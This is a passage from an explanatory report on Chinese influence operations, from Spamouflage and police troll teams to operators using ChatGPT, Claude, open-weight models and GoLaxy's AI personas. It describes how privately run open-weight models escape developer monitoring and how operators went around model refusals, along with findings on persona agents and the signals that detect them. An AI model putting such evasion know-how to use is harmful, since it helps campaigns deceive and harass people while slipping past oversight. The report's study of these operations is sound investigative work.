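The operator gets this secrecy only by controlling the machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. An operator would have to own or rent a group of servers, or use a copy hosted by someone else. Releasing the weights allows other organizations to host the model, as *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains. Those hosts could monitor their customers much as the developer would.

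Smaller models avoid this problem. Olejnik tested four that run on commodity hardware, giving each one eight political personas, from far left to far right. The test used 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. In each discussion, each model wrote two replies as each persona, one to the original post and one to a comment that had changed the poster's mind, for a total of 11,520 texts.

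The persona's design affected the results more than the choice of model did. When the model had to answer a counter-argument, its texts followed the persona's ideology more closely and were more often extreme. An operator who wanted moderate, friendly personas might therefore find them becoming harsher when they reply to people who disagree, which is where an agent is supposed to be useful.

One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, scored all the texts, including its own, and no person rated them. This supports Olejnik's claim that a small operation could automate both the writing and the quality control. It is much weaker evidence that the personas would convince a human reader.

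Speed is unlikely to be a serious limit either. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, each round took about an hour on a machine with two data-centre graphics processors, so each of the 50 agents had a turn about once an hour, more often than most real people post.

### The traces that remain

Running a model privately hides how the operator produces posts, but the posts still appear on someone else's platform. The accounts need logins and internet connections, and a fake news site needs a domain and a server. LKM, the French advertising agency, registered the domains for its fake news sites within ten weeks, and most of the accounts that commented on the sites' stories dated from June and July 2025, patterns that using an open-weight model would not have changed.

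Accounts are also harder to get than agents. An operator can start another hundred agents by running the same program again, but each agent needs an account that the platform has not blocked. IntelEye could use only about a tenth of the accounts it bought.

The agents' behaviour can also reveal them. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, posts by campaign agents were far more alike than those by ordinary users, although the same model wrote both. Olejnik suggests looking for personas that are too consistent, since a real person's tone and opinions vary more between conversations. These signals may not last. The simulated agents were not told to hide their coordination, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect real operators to train agents to imitate genuine grassroots activity.

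### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

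Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 tests and found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private tests may be the better guide.

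Closed models' lead can also be narrow. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its launch, before Moonshot had released the weights. That put it above three leading closed models, which all scored 53, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. It came out too late to have been used in the campaigns reported in September.

A lag of a few months matters little for writing short political comments. Orlando and colleagues got agents running on a 2024 model to coordinate, and Olejnik's personas ran on models about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag matters more for long technical jobs, such as building the software that manages the accounts. But an operator can use a closed model for the programming, as the Malaysian platform's builders did, and an open one for the posts.

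## How did Chinese influence operations work before generative AI?

Before language models, Chinese operators ran large campaigns by buying accounts in bulk and having office staff paste prepared comments into them. The best-documented case is Spamouflage, which started by attacking exiled critics and the Hong Kong protesters. By 2024, its accounts were posing as American voters.

### The discovery of Spamouflage

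In August 2019, Twitter published data on 936 accounts from what it called a state-backed operation against the protests in Hong Kong. They were the most active part of a spam network of about 200,000 accounts, according to DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives* (2019). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Tweeting through the Great Firewall* (2019) found signs that the operators had built the campaign hastily from old spam accounts. It also described earlier campaigns against individual opponents, including the émigré billionaire Guo Wengui and the publisher Gui Minhai.

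The research firm Graphika followed links in Twitter's data to a YouTube channel called Rumor Shredder, which mostly attacked Guo. A cruder network on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook surrounded the channel. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, named this network "Spamouflage Dragon" because it used spam as camouflage. Its accounts mixed attacks on Guo or the protesters with cat videos, recipes and landscapes.

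The accounts' disguises fooled few people. Two Facebook accounts, "Helena Hart" and "Regina Montgomery", published the same posts in the same order. Some YouTube accounts copied videos so badly that the clips stopped after two seconds. A channel called "Michael Welsh" had more than 796,000 views, nearly all for episodes of a 1970s British sitcom. In June 2019, after posting nothing for more than two years, it uploaded a video supporting Hong Kong's extradition law. That video got 45 views. Several Facebook accounts had apparently belonged to young men in Bangladesh before they began posting in Chinese, and a friend of one of the men asked him in Bengali what he had said.

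Graphika found more than 120 such accounts and pages on Facebook, and almost nobody outside the network reacted to them. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora took the hurried, amateurish work as a sign that unknown individuals, rather than a state, were running the network. By 2024, Graphika had changed its mind and attributed Spamouflage to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence.

The network kept returning after takedowns. *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, reported that in early 2020 its operators created new accounts and revived dormant ones to post about Hong Kong, critics of the Chinese government and COVID-19. English-language videos followed that June. Graphika's fourth report on the network was the first to find measurable reach, which came through real influencers in Latin America, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong.

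Google and the cybersecurity firm Mandiant call the same network DRAGONBRIDGE. It was the most prolific influence operation that Google's threat analysts tracked, according to *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024). But most of its content was low-quality and had no political message, and only a small fraction of the accounts posted about current events.

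### Meta's takedown in August 2023

Platforms had been removing separate clusters of this activity since 2019. In August 2023, Meta tied them together as one operation for the first time, as Rosen (2023), in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, announced. The investigation had begun with public reports of activity against a human-rights group in late 2022. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023), in *Second Quarter Adversarial Threat Report*, give these figures for what Meta removed:

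| Type | Number removed | Followers or members |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 7,704 | Not given |
| Facebook Pages | 954 | About 560,000 |
| Facebook Groups | 15 | Fewer than 10 |
| Instagram accounts | 15 | About 870 |

The 560,000 followers were mostly useless to the operators. The operators had probably bought the Pages from spam sellers, along with fake followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the operation was not trying to reach. They often used a Page without changing it first. One Page that had carried lingerie advertisements in Chinese switched abruptly to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan.

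Meta found the operation on more than 50 platforms and forums, including Reddit, Pinterest, TripAdvisor and the Nigerian forum Nairaland. As the large platforms got better at blocking it, the operators increasingly posted articles on small sites and shared the links on bigger ones. They wrote mainly in Chinese and English, with some French and smaller amounts of about a dozen other languages, including Latin and Welsh. The posts praised China and its policies in Xinjiang, and attacked the United States, Western foreign policy and critics such as the journalist Jiayang Fan and the virologist Yan Limeng.

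Clusters of accounts in different parts of China posted during what looked like office hours. Activity was high in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, paused at lunch and supper, and ended with a burst in the evening. Some clusters hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, often in the United States, and the same text. Hundreds of accounts posted identical comments about their supposed personal experiences, occasionally with a serial number still attached, as though someone had copied them from a numbered list.

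Operators rarely proofread what they published. One headline promised the "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", and posts about George Floyd called him "Freud". In September 2022, accounts were still describing a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, as upcoming, though she had made it the month before. Such mistakes also helped investigators, who could search for a misspelled headline and find the same article on dozens of sites.

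The operators sometimes put in more effort. To blame the United States for COVID-19, they apparently wrote a 66-page "research paper", which consistently misspelled the names of its main characters, and put it on Zenodo, a site where anyone can deposit research. They made two videos about the paper and wrote an article that cited the paper and embedded the videos. They posted the article on several blogging sites and used other accounts to spread the links. Readers of the article would have seen what looked like independent sources.

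Meta linked the Spamouflage network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" but did not say which police body had given the orders. Hanhijärvi places the network under the guidance of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's national police.

### The charges against Chinese police officers

Four months before Meta's takedown, US prosecutors charged 34 officers of that ministry over a similar operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to the "912 Special Project Working Group", which worked from a ministry building in Beijing. Lawfare reports that the charges were conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. Prosecutors believed all 34 were in China, so the case may never go to trial.

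An FBI affidavit describes a group that worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten officers, according to SC Media. The group allegedly created thousands of personas. Even 2,000 would be about 59 for each officer charged, although some personas were probably inactive and the group may have had other members. Nobody could give that many personas distinct lives by hand, which may be one reason so many accounts of this period had so little personality.

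The ministry's headquarters chose the topics, including Hong Kong, the war in Ukraine, and the unrest after George Floyd's death. New members received a guide with instructions to open accounts using temporary email addresses, post official government content, and interact with other users so they would not seem to be flooding a platform.

According to the Justice Department's announcement, the group also tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without being detected. This is the best evidence of how Chinese operators measured their staff, but the announcement does not mention a required number of posts.

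Much of the work was personal harassment. Under a standing order from headquarters, officers allegedly used their accounts to send one critic death threats and demand that US authorities arrest that person. They also flooded an activist's video meeting with loud music, screams and threats. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes a typical exchange from September 2021. A Facebook user supposedly from the Philippines posted a video mocking a critic who had fled to New York, and "Lacey Sutton" replied, in Chinese, that he was "really disgusting". Many of the profiles shown in the complaint had at most a dozen followers, according to Engadget.

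The 912 group and Spamouflage shared methods, targets and a link to the police, but they may not have been the same organization. Prosecutors described the 912 group as one office in Beijing, whereas Meta found Spamouflage operators scattered across China. The 912 group could have been part of Spamouflage or a separate unit that received similar instructions.

### The campaign against rare earths companies

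In 2022, Spamouflage began targeting rivals of Chinese businesses, including the Australian rare earths company Lynas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their production. Lynas was planning a processing plant in Texas and had a $120 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Fake accounts, some implying that their owners lived in Texas, claimed that the plant would damage the environment and called for protests, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*, which describes research by Mandiant.

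The operators looked for people who might already agree with them. In *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms*, Siddiqui (2022) reported for Reuters that some accounts joined a public Facebook group for environmentalists and alleged that the mining companies and the US government would expose local people to radioactive contamination. Others quoted American politicians and commentators from across the political spectrum. In *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, Zhang (2022) also identified audiences in Australia and Malaysia, and called this the network's first campaign against a commercial entity for strategic purposes.

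The accounts also responded to news about the industry. They attacked President Biden's decision of 31 March to use emergency powers to increase American mining of critical minerals. In June they turned to Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth, after both announced new plans.

The campaign produced no protests, but the accounts posted photographs of older protests in Malaysia to suggest that it had. Lynas and Appia said they had learned of the campaign from Mandiant, and Appia's chief executive said the company had investigated and "couldn't figure out anything". By August, Lynas was reporting bot posts every day. Its chief executive, Amanda Lacaze, told The Japan Times (2022) that the posts were easy to spot because "the messages are exactly the same".

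Mandiant attributed the posts to DRAGONBRIDGE but did not have enough data to name the organization behind it. The choice of targets suggests a government interest. OpenAI pointed out in June 2026 that China's 2021 five-year plan prioritized advanced rare earth materials, and compared the campaign with later attacks on its own reputation. OpenAI has a stake in that comparison because it was a target, but the timing is consistent with a government campaign. It is also consistent with a campaign by a Chinese mining company that wanted to hurt its competitors, or by an official who had read the plan and wanted to please superiors.

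### Posing as American voters

The 912 group and the rare earths campaign had already posed as Americans before 2024, but the attention to elections was new. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) describes Spamouflage's gradual shift toward them. In 2020 Spamouflage often criticized the US political system but seldom mentioned elections directly. Before the 2022 midterms it attacked both parties and their leaders. From mid-2023 it increasingly attacked candidates and cast doubt on the electoral process, and more of its accounts claimed to belong to American voters.

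In April 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, found four accounts posing as Trump supporters, a tactic nicknamed "MAGAflage", according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024). That September, Graphika also found 15 accounts on X, one on TikTok and a fake news outlet. These accounts criticized Biden, Trump and Kamala Harris, and posted about guns, homelessness, racial inequality and the war in Gaza. Some of the material was almost certainly AI-generated, but the accounts also reposted a good deal from real Americans.

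These personas were more fully developed than the old spam accounts. One supposed anti-war activist explained a three-week silence by citing a relapse of depression and a doctor's advice to go out and relax. Another account had been a Korean-language version of Deep Red, an established Spamouflage outlet, before it became "Common fireman", with American flags in its profile and posts about US politics.

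The operators still gave themselves away. Fortune (2024) reported that one account's biography read "Broken English, brilliant brain, I love Trump". A persona presented as a journalism student with "no home in America" posted the Chinese for "hydro bill hydro bill", then deleted it. When another persona advertised an online community called "NO WAR", the caption appeared in Chinese, probably because the operator was using X in that language. The community had 25 members, 11 of whom were among the 15 accounts Graphika had identified.

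One persona found an audience. It began on X as a military veteran in New York, then became a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally a 31-year-old influencer in Florida who ran the "Harlan Report". Its TikTok account posted a video mocking Biden that got 1.5 million views.

Researchers differed on how well the new approach worked. Graphika found that, with this exception, Spamouflage's accounts had gained no significant traction. According to *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought that Spamouflage had had limited success with real Americans but began to do better in mid-2023, when it started to target Trump supporters. Both findings can be right because Graphika treated the "MAGAflage" accounts as a separate cluster. Those accounts had a narrower audience and a clearer political identity, which may have made it easier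 to join a real community.

### Police, propaganda bodies and contractors

The strongest evidence points to the police. If the US charges are accurate, police headquarters chose the subjects and its own officers ran the accounts. Meta's evidence suggests a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which someone at the centre supplied text and internet access to teams around the country.

Contractors did some of the work for other operations. In its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report Q1 2023*, Meta attributed one Chinese network to an IT company. Meta also reported that, around the same time, Chinese networks began using methods it knew from commercial troll farms and public relations firms elsewhere. They set up a front media company in the West, hired freelance writers, offered to recruit protesters and co-opted a charity in Africa.

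Other companies specialized in fake news sites. Google identified four Chinese public relations firms that ran large networks of sites posing as independent news outlets, and had blocked more than 1,000 of these sites from its search results since 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*. Such a firm can use the same sites for several clients.

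The part played by propaganda bodies is harder to document. Hanhijärvi writes that party and state bodies generally direct the companies, celebrities and influencers involved, and make sure they follow the government's line. In the police case, officers were told to post government content, but the charges do not identify which propaganda office wrote it. The police also wrote articles and made videos themselves, and some contractors appear to have worked for provincial governments, so the evidence does not support a simple chain in which propagandists write, police supervise and contractors post.

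### Persuasion, harassment or quotas?

Researchers have explained the purpose of all this activity in different ways, partly because they were looking at different accounts.

Mandiant thought the rare earths campaign was meant to persuade. The Hacker News (2022) reports that the operators wanted to start environmental protests against the companies. Graphika thought the fake voters were meant to make the United States look like a declining power with weak leaders. Inventing a worried Texan or a depressed activist makes little sense unless the operators hoped real Americans would believe the story. They could have had this aim despite low engagement, since an operator who publishes enough posts may expect one to go viral eventually, as Harlan's did.

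US prosecutors emphasized harassment and the drowning out of critics. Accounts can do both without an audience, because only the victim has to read a death threat, and a few people playing loud music can ruin a meeting. Counts of likes and followers would therefore understate what the 912 group achieved.

Meta raised a third possibility, that the operators "may simply have been trying to achieve a production quota". Spamouflage accounts typically posted the same article five to ten times over a few days. Spreading copies across many sites made the articles harder to remove, but a quota would also explain the repetition, the old news about Pelosi, and the comments that fake accounts left under one another's posts. This is a guess from behaviour, and nobody has published a document that sets such a quota. The 912 group's rewards would have discouraged repetition, since repeating an article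 makes an account easier to catch.

Meta's report also discusses the firms behind a Russian operation. These firms had reason to exaggerate their results and to continue ineffective work as long as the client paid. Chinese contractors would have the same incentives, and a police team with performance targets might behave similarly.

Quotas explain the work's poor quality better than its purpose. Officials could have wanted to silence exiles and persuade Texans, while the people posting mainly wanted to finish the day's tasks.

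## How had Chinese operators used AI before this campaign?

Chinese operators first used chatbots to speed up work their staff already did by hand. In May 2024, OpenAI disclosed that Spamouflage had used its models to write comments and help with code. Over the next two years, the company also caught Chinese users planning a smear campaign, polishing reports on their operations and asking for software to log in to social media accounts. OpenAI did not describe an agent running the accounts by itself in any of these cases. The closest example is a system being tested at GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose apparent internal documents leaked in 2025.

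Chinese state-linked operators had consistently been among the first to use AI to scale up their work, Jack Stubbs of Graphika said in Reuters' *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, but the results were usually poor.

### Nine-emdash Line

In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning a small network of ChatGPT accounts that may have belonged to a covert operation from China. It named the operation "Nine-emdash Line", after both the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea, and the em dashes that ChatGPT left in the operation's posts.

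Many of the posts attacked countries that dispute those claims. The operators asked for English posts accusing Vietnam of damaging the sea's environment and Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos of taking drugs. They shared the drug accusation alongside a video that the Philippine government had already denounced as a deepfake or digitally altered. OpenAI's models had not made the video. The operators also asked for large sets of Cantonese comments against Hong Kong democracy activists such as Jimmy Lai, and a few posts about American problems such as fentanyl.

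One operator attacked activists and then had ChatGPT write a reply defending them, which a second fake account posted. The exchange looked like a disagreement between two strangers, but every reaction to it came from the network's own accounts.

The operators also used ChatGPT for some of their research. They asked it for niche forums with little moderation, common Tibetan names (probably for fake accounts), and advice on starting a TikTok challenge around the hashtag #MyImmigrantStory. OpenAI thought a search engine would have worked about as well.

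Most of the posts got little or no reaction, and OpenAI rated the operation Category Two because it used several platforms. The accounts had stock photos and default usernames, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com found some of them independently. Those accounts kept posting on X after OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users, so the operators had either found another model or gone back to writing the posts themselves. The network resembled Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link between the two.

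### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The most detailed view of a Chinese operator's work comes from one ChatGPT account. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. This user mostly had ChatGPT edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports included staff numbers, tactics and failures that outsiders rarely see.

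In mid-October 2025, the user also asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts:

1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
2. Criticize her position on immigrants, and send complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents.
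3. Stir up pressure over the cost of living, through fake accounts and local internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Direct public anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

Only the last part answered what Takaichi had said. The others used complaints that Japanese voters might already have had.

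ChatGPT refused to help, but the operation went ahead. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The refusal had delayed the operators by about two weeks at most. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, they had probably turned to a different model. They could also have finished the plan themselves, since the refused request already contained its main ideas.

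According to the status report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". It covered the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found a small number of posts using it from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, though apparently not with OpenAI's models. In November, other accounts spread the same memes under a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, so perhaps no fluent speaker had checked the first one. The campaign's most popular YouTube video had four views, and its most popular Pixiv meme had 108.

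### Staff, accounts and local models

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user described. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded only that the total was at least in the hundreds. If each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments had a team of 300, the total would be about 9,300 people, but the reports do not give the size of the other teams.

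Those operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and worked on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat as well as more than 300 foreign platforms. The user counted millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones.

The reports mentioned over 100 tactics for silencing critics. Operators buried conversations under irrelevant posts, spread rumours, hacked livestreams and pressured dissidents' families. They provoked people into angry replies, then reported those replies to the platform as abuse. They once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the person's public statements had broken the law.

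AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork. The user's unit apparently relied mainly on open-weight models running on its own machines. According to a monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. Some false complaints to platforms included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. But OpenAI disclosed nothing from the reports that describes a model choosing what an account should do next, and an organization that had automated those choices would be unlikely to have needed 300 people in one province.

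### Checking the user's claims

OpenAI saw the prompts, its model's refusal and the text of the status reports. It did not see the operations themselves, so it searched the internet for traces of them.

| Claim in the status reports | What OpenAI found elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag against Takaichi | The same hashtag, on accounts mostly created in late October 2025 |
| They built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website exposing personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 |
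| They faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian | An X account that posted an obituary in August 2023, and a news report of the hoax |
| Mass complaints made X restrict the account of the critic Hui Bo | A restricted account and many imitations of it, but no proof of the complaints |
| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts imitating Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| 300 operators worked in one province | Nothing that could confirm the number |
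| Teams tried DeepSeek and Qwen models | Nothing that could confirm it |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials | Nothing reported |

The hashtag and the website's name are the strongest matches, because both are odd phrases that an outsider would be unlikely to invent. The false obituary is weaker evidence, because Voice of America's Chinese service had described that hoax in October 2023 and the user could have read about it.

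An X account also linked two of the campaigns. In November 2025, it posted five tweets with the hashtag against Takaichi. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it wrote nine replies to Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li". The replies insulted Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the user had described attacks on both.

These numbers come from the user's own reports. Police staff have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors, and the 300 "operators" might include people who posted once a week. But the reports also included embarrassing figures that someone trying to boast would have left out. According to the reports, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3 percent, had received more than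 300 shares or comments.

The user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI took this seriously because of the physical and psychological harassment that accompanied the posts. Three of the targets whose accounts it checked, including Li and Hui, were still active at the end of November 2025.

CyberScoop points out that OpenAI had evidence of only one account used by the agency, which is a narrow basis for the company's conclusion that Chinese law enforcement has a strategy of this kind. The conclusion is more believable because it fits the US charges against 34 police officers in 2023 and Meta's attribution of Spamouflage that year, both of which rest on other evidence.

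### Data centres and tariffs

In June 2026, OpenAI described two more clusters of ChatGPT accounts, which it had banned. The accounts probably originated in China, and their users wrote prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. The activity dated from late 2025 and early 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026).

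OpenAI called the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators, probably a government contractor's social media team, wanted Americans to blame AI for their electricity bills. They took an article from a real regional newspaper about a power grid's capacity auction, which pays suppliers to guarantee future supply, and used ChatGPT to turn it into comic strips and short comments. The argument was that data centres raised demand, which raised auction prices, which households paid. Fake accounts on X posted the results next to links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign was against data centres.

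This cluster also targeted Chinese people living abroad. Its operators asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. Another target was a former Chinese police officer living in the United States who criticized China online. Posing as Chinese immigrants there, including students, mothers and clerks, the operators drafted messages urging a YouTuber to get the officer to talk about American policy failures. The messages misrepresented who was asking but did not need to make false claims about the United States. OpenAI had apparently not seen this tactic before.

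The operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and to manage interactions across several social media platforms. Such code can be part of an agent, but it can equally well automate routine office work. OpenAI did not report that a model made decisions for the accounts, or say whether the operators used the code.

Their work reports described plans that were more ambitious than their posts. One report proposed Facebook personas with believable daily lives, which would begin with lifestyle content and comment on one another's posts. The team planned to combine this with paid advertisements and test which topics and formats worked. It would keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity to hide the coordination from Facebook. OpenAI did not report finding a Facebook network that matched the plan.

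The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", targeted a wider audience. Its operators asked for comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. The messages accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology and of betraying its allies for profit. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but left out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested attacks on Israel, antisemitic claims about "Jewish capital" and insults for Chinese dissidents, often in bulk and with a length limit for each comment.

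One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a website with coordinated comments. The prompts also used Chinese police vocabulary, for example in requests to assess the risk that a protest or a case of school bullying would damage public opinion. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for.

A related group of X accounts claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. Its models do not seem to have written these posts, but the accounts repeatedly shared material from "Tech and Tariffs" and had few or no followers. X suspended them independently.

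OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One because the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread. It also found no meaningful spread for "Data Center Bandwagon", but did not rate that cluster separately. OpenAI wrote that the cluster's material went to multiple platforms, although the examples it gave are from X. If the material did appear on multiple platforms, Category Two would fit the scale's definition better.

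OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. But it acknowledges in its report that the concerns about energy prices already existed and that the debate is legitimate. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China".

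X later looked for such accounts itself. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations, about 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. That is about one in a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with the article's headline.

Both clusters used ChatGPT to criticize American technology policy, and OpenAI could not tell why they had not chosen a Chinese model. The operators may have found that ChatGPT wrote better English.

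### Chinese users in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and does not say that any of them originated in China. This is weak evidence that Chinese operators had stopped or slowed down, because the report covers only the use of Claude and Anthropic selected cases that were notable or new. If the police user's account of local models is accurate, much of the Chinese work would have been invisible to Anthropic.

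The absence is also partly due to how Anthropic classified its cases. It put four China-based operations in its chapter on surveillance, though one of them included an influence campaign. In that operation, a user whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government was tracking Uyghurs in Syria and planned to attack Uyghur diaspora journalists with mass complaints and bot networks. Claude declined to create fake personas on a large scale for this user. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

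The other three operations mostly produced reports for officials. In one, a contractor used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and rewrite critical coverage in approved terms, such as "Taiwan authorities" for Taiwan's government. In another, a local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its daily briefings. Most of what the police user did with ChatGPT was similar office work.

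### GoLaxy

GoLaxy sells systems for monitoring and steering public opinion. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to what appeared to be 399 pages of the company's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein examined them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin. *The GoLaxy Documents* now makes the archive public, with an introduction by Goldstein and Benson.

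In one of the documents, a pitch to officials, GoLaxy describes GoPro, a propaganda system that about 50 of its staff had built. The system gathered data from 8 million sources on Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States, India and other places. For Hong Kong's national security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, it searched 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong, and picked out more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets. GoLaxy's clients could then answer these people quickly by looking for errors in their arguments or disagreements among people on the same side. One suggestion was to quote Elon Musk's remarks on China's handling of the pandemic.

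The pitch describes the security law as recent, so the text dates from about 2020, two years before ChatGPT. GoPro therefore started without today's chatbots, as a system for finding targets and arguments.

Other parts of the archive describe the AI personas. Axios reports that GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model to create personas that could adapt their messages to an audience. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, about three months before Goldstein received the link. The researchers also told Lawfare about GoLaxy operations during Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in January 2024. Both came before the model's release, so personas running on it cannot have taken part, although earlier ones might have.

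The archive also contains profiles of Americans, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress and 2,000 other public figures. The Record reports that the personas were active in Hong Kong and Taiwan and "possibly" in the United States. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* goes further and says GoLaxy used AI tools to influence US politicians. The profiles are evidence of interest in these people, but they don't prove that GoLaxy tried to influence them, because a company might compile thousands of profiles to impress a customer.

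GoLaxy denies the allegations. After The New York Times asked it for comment, pages began to disappear from its website, including a whole section on its government relationships. The deletions suggest the company wanted less attention, but they do not prove the documents are authentic.

GoLaxy's relationship with the state is also disputed. In the pitch, the company claims that the State Council's office for Hong Kong and Macao, the Ministry of State Security and military intelligence had all adopted parts of GoPro. According to Defense One (2025), there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. But *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) found evidence of a connection beyond the documents. GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients, and its chairman is deputy director of an institute at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.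 It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GoLaxy worked for the state, but much less certain that a particular ministry ordered a particular campaign.

Researchers also differ on how well the personas worked. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes the system as though it were in use, with GoLaxy profiling its targets and then manipulating them through adaptable personas. According to Ohlberg, GoLaxy was experimenting with autonomous systems that could write and spread comments, reposts and likes, but the fake accounts in its files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. *GoLaxy in the News* (The Wire China, 2025) puts its 2022 valuation at only $44.2 million.

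Avoiding detection also limited how fast GoLaxy could grow. Each persona posted from one device with a stable internet address and kept to one time zone, as a real person would. This made the accounts harder to link to each other, but each new persona took more work.

GoLaxy has many competitors. In 2016, the central government required official bodies at every level to respond quickly to public anger online, and police bureaus, courts, hospitals and universities became regular buyers of monitoring software. Many suppliers also sell systems for managing paid or volunteer commenters. Ohlberg found that even officials in minor cities wanted their suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there.

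Language models are especially useful for that foreign work because Chinese agencies can find plenty of people to comment in Chinese but few who write well in other languages. In April 2026, most of the systems on sale still depended on human operators. The main features of one "smart" commenting product were monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

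## What was new about the September 2026 campaign?

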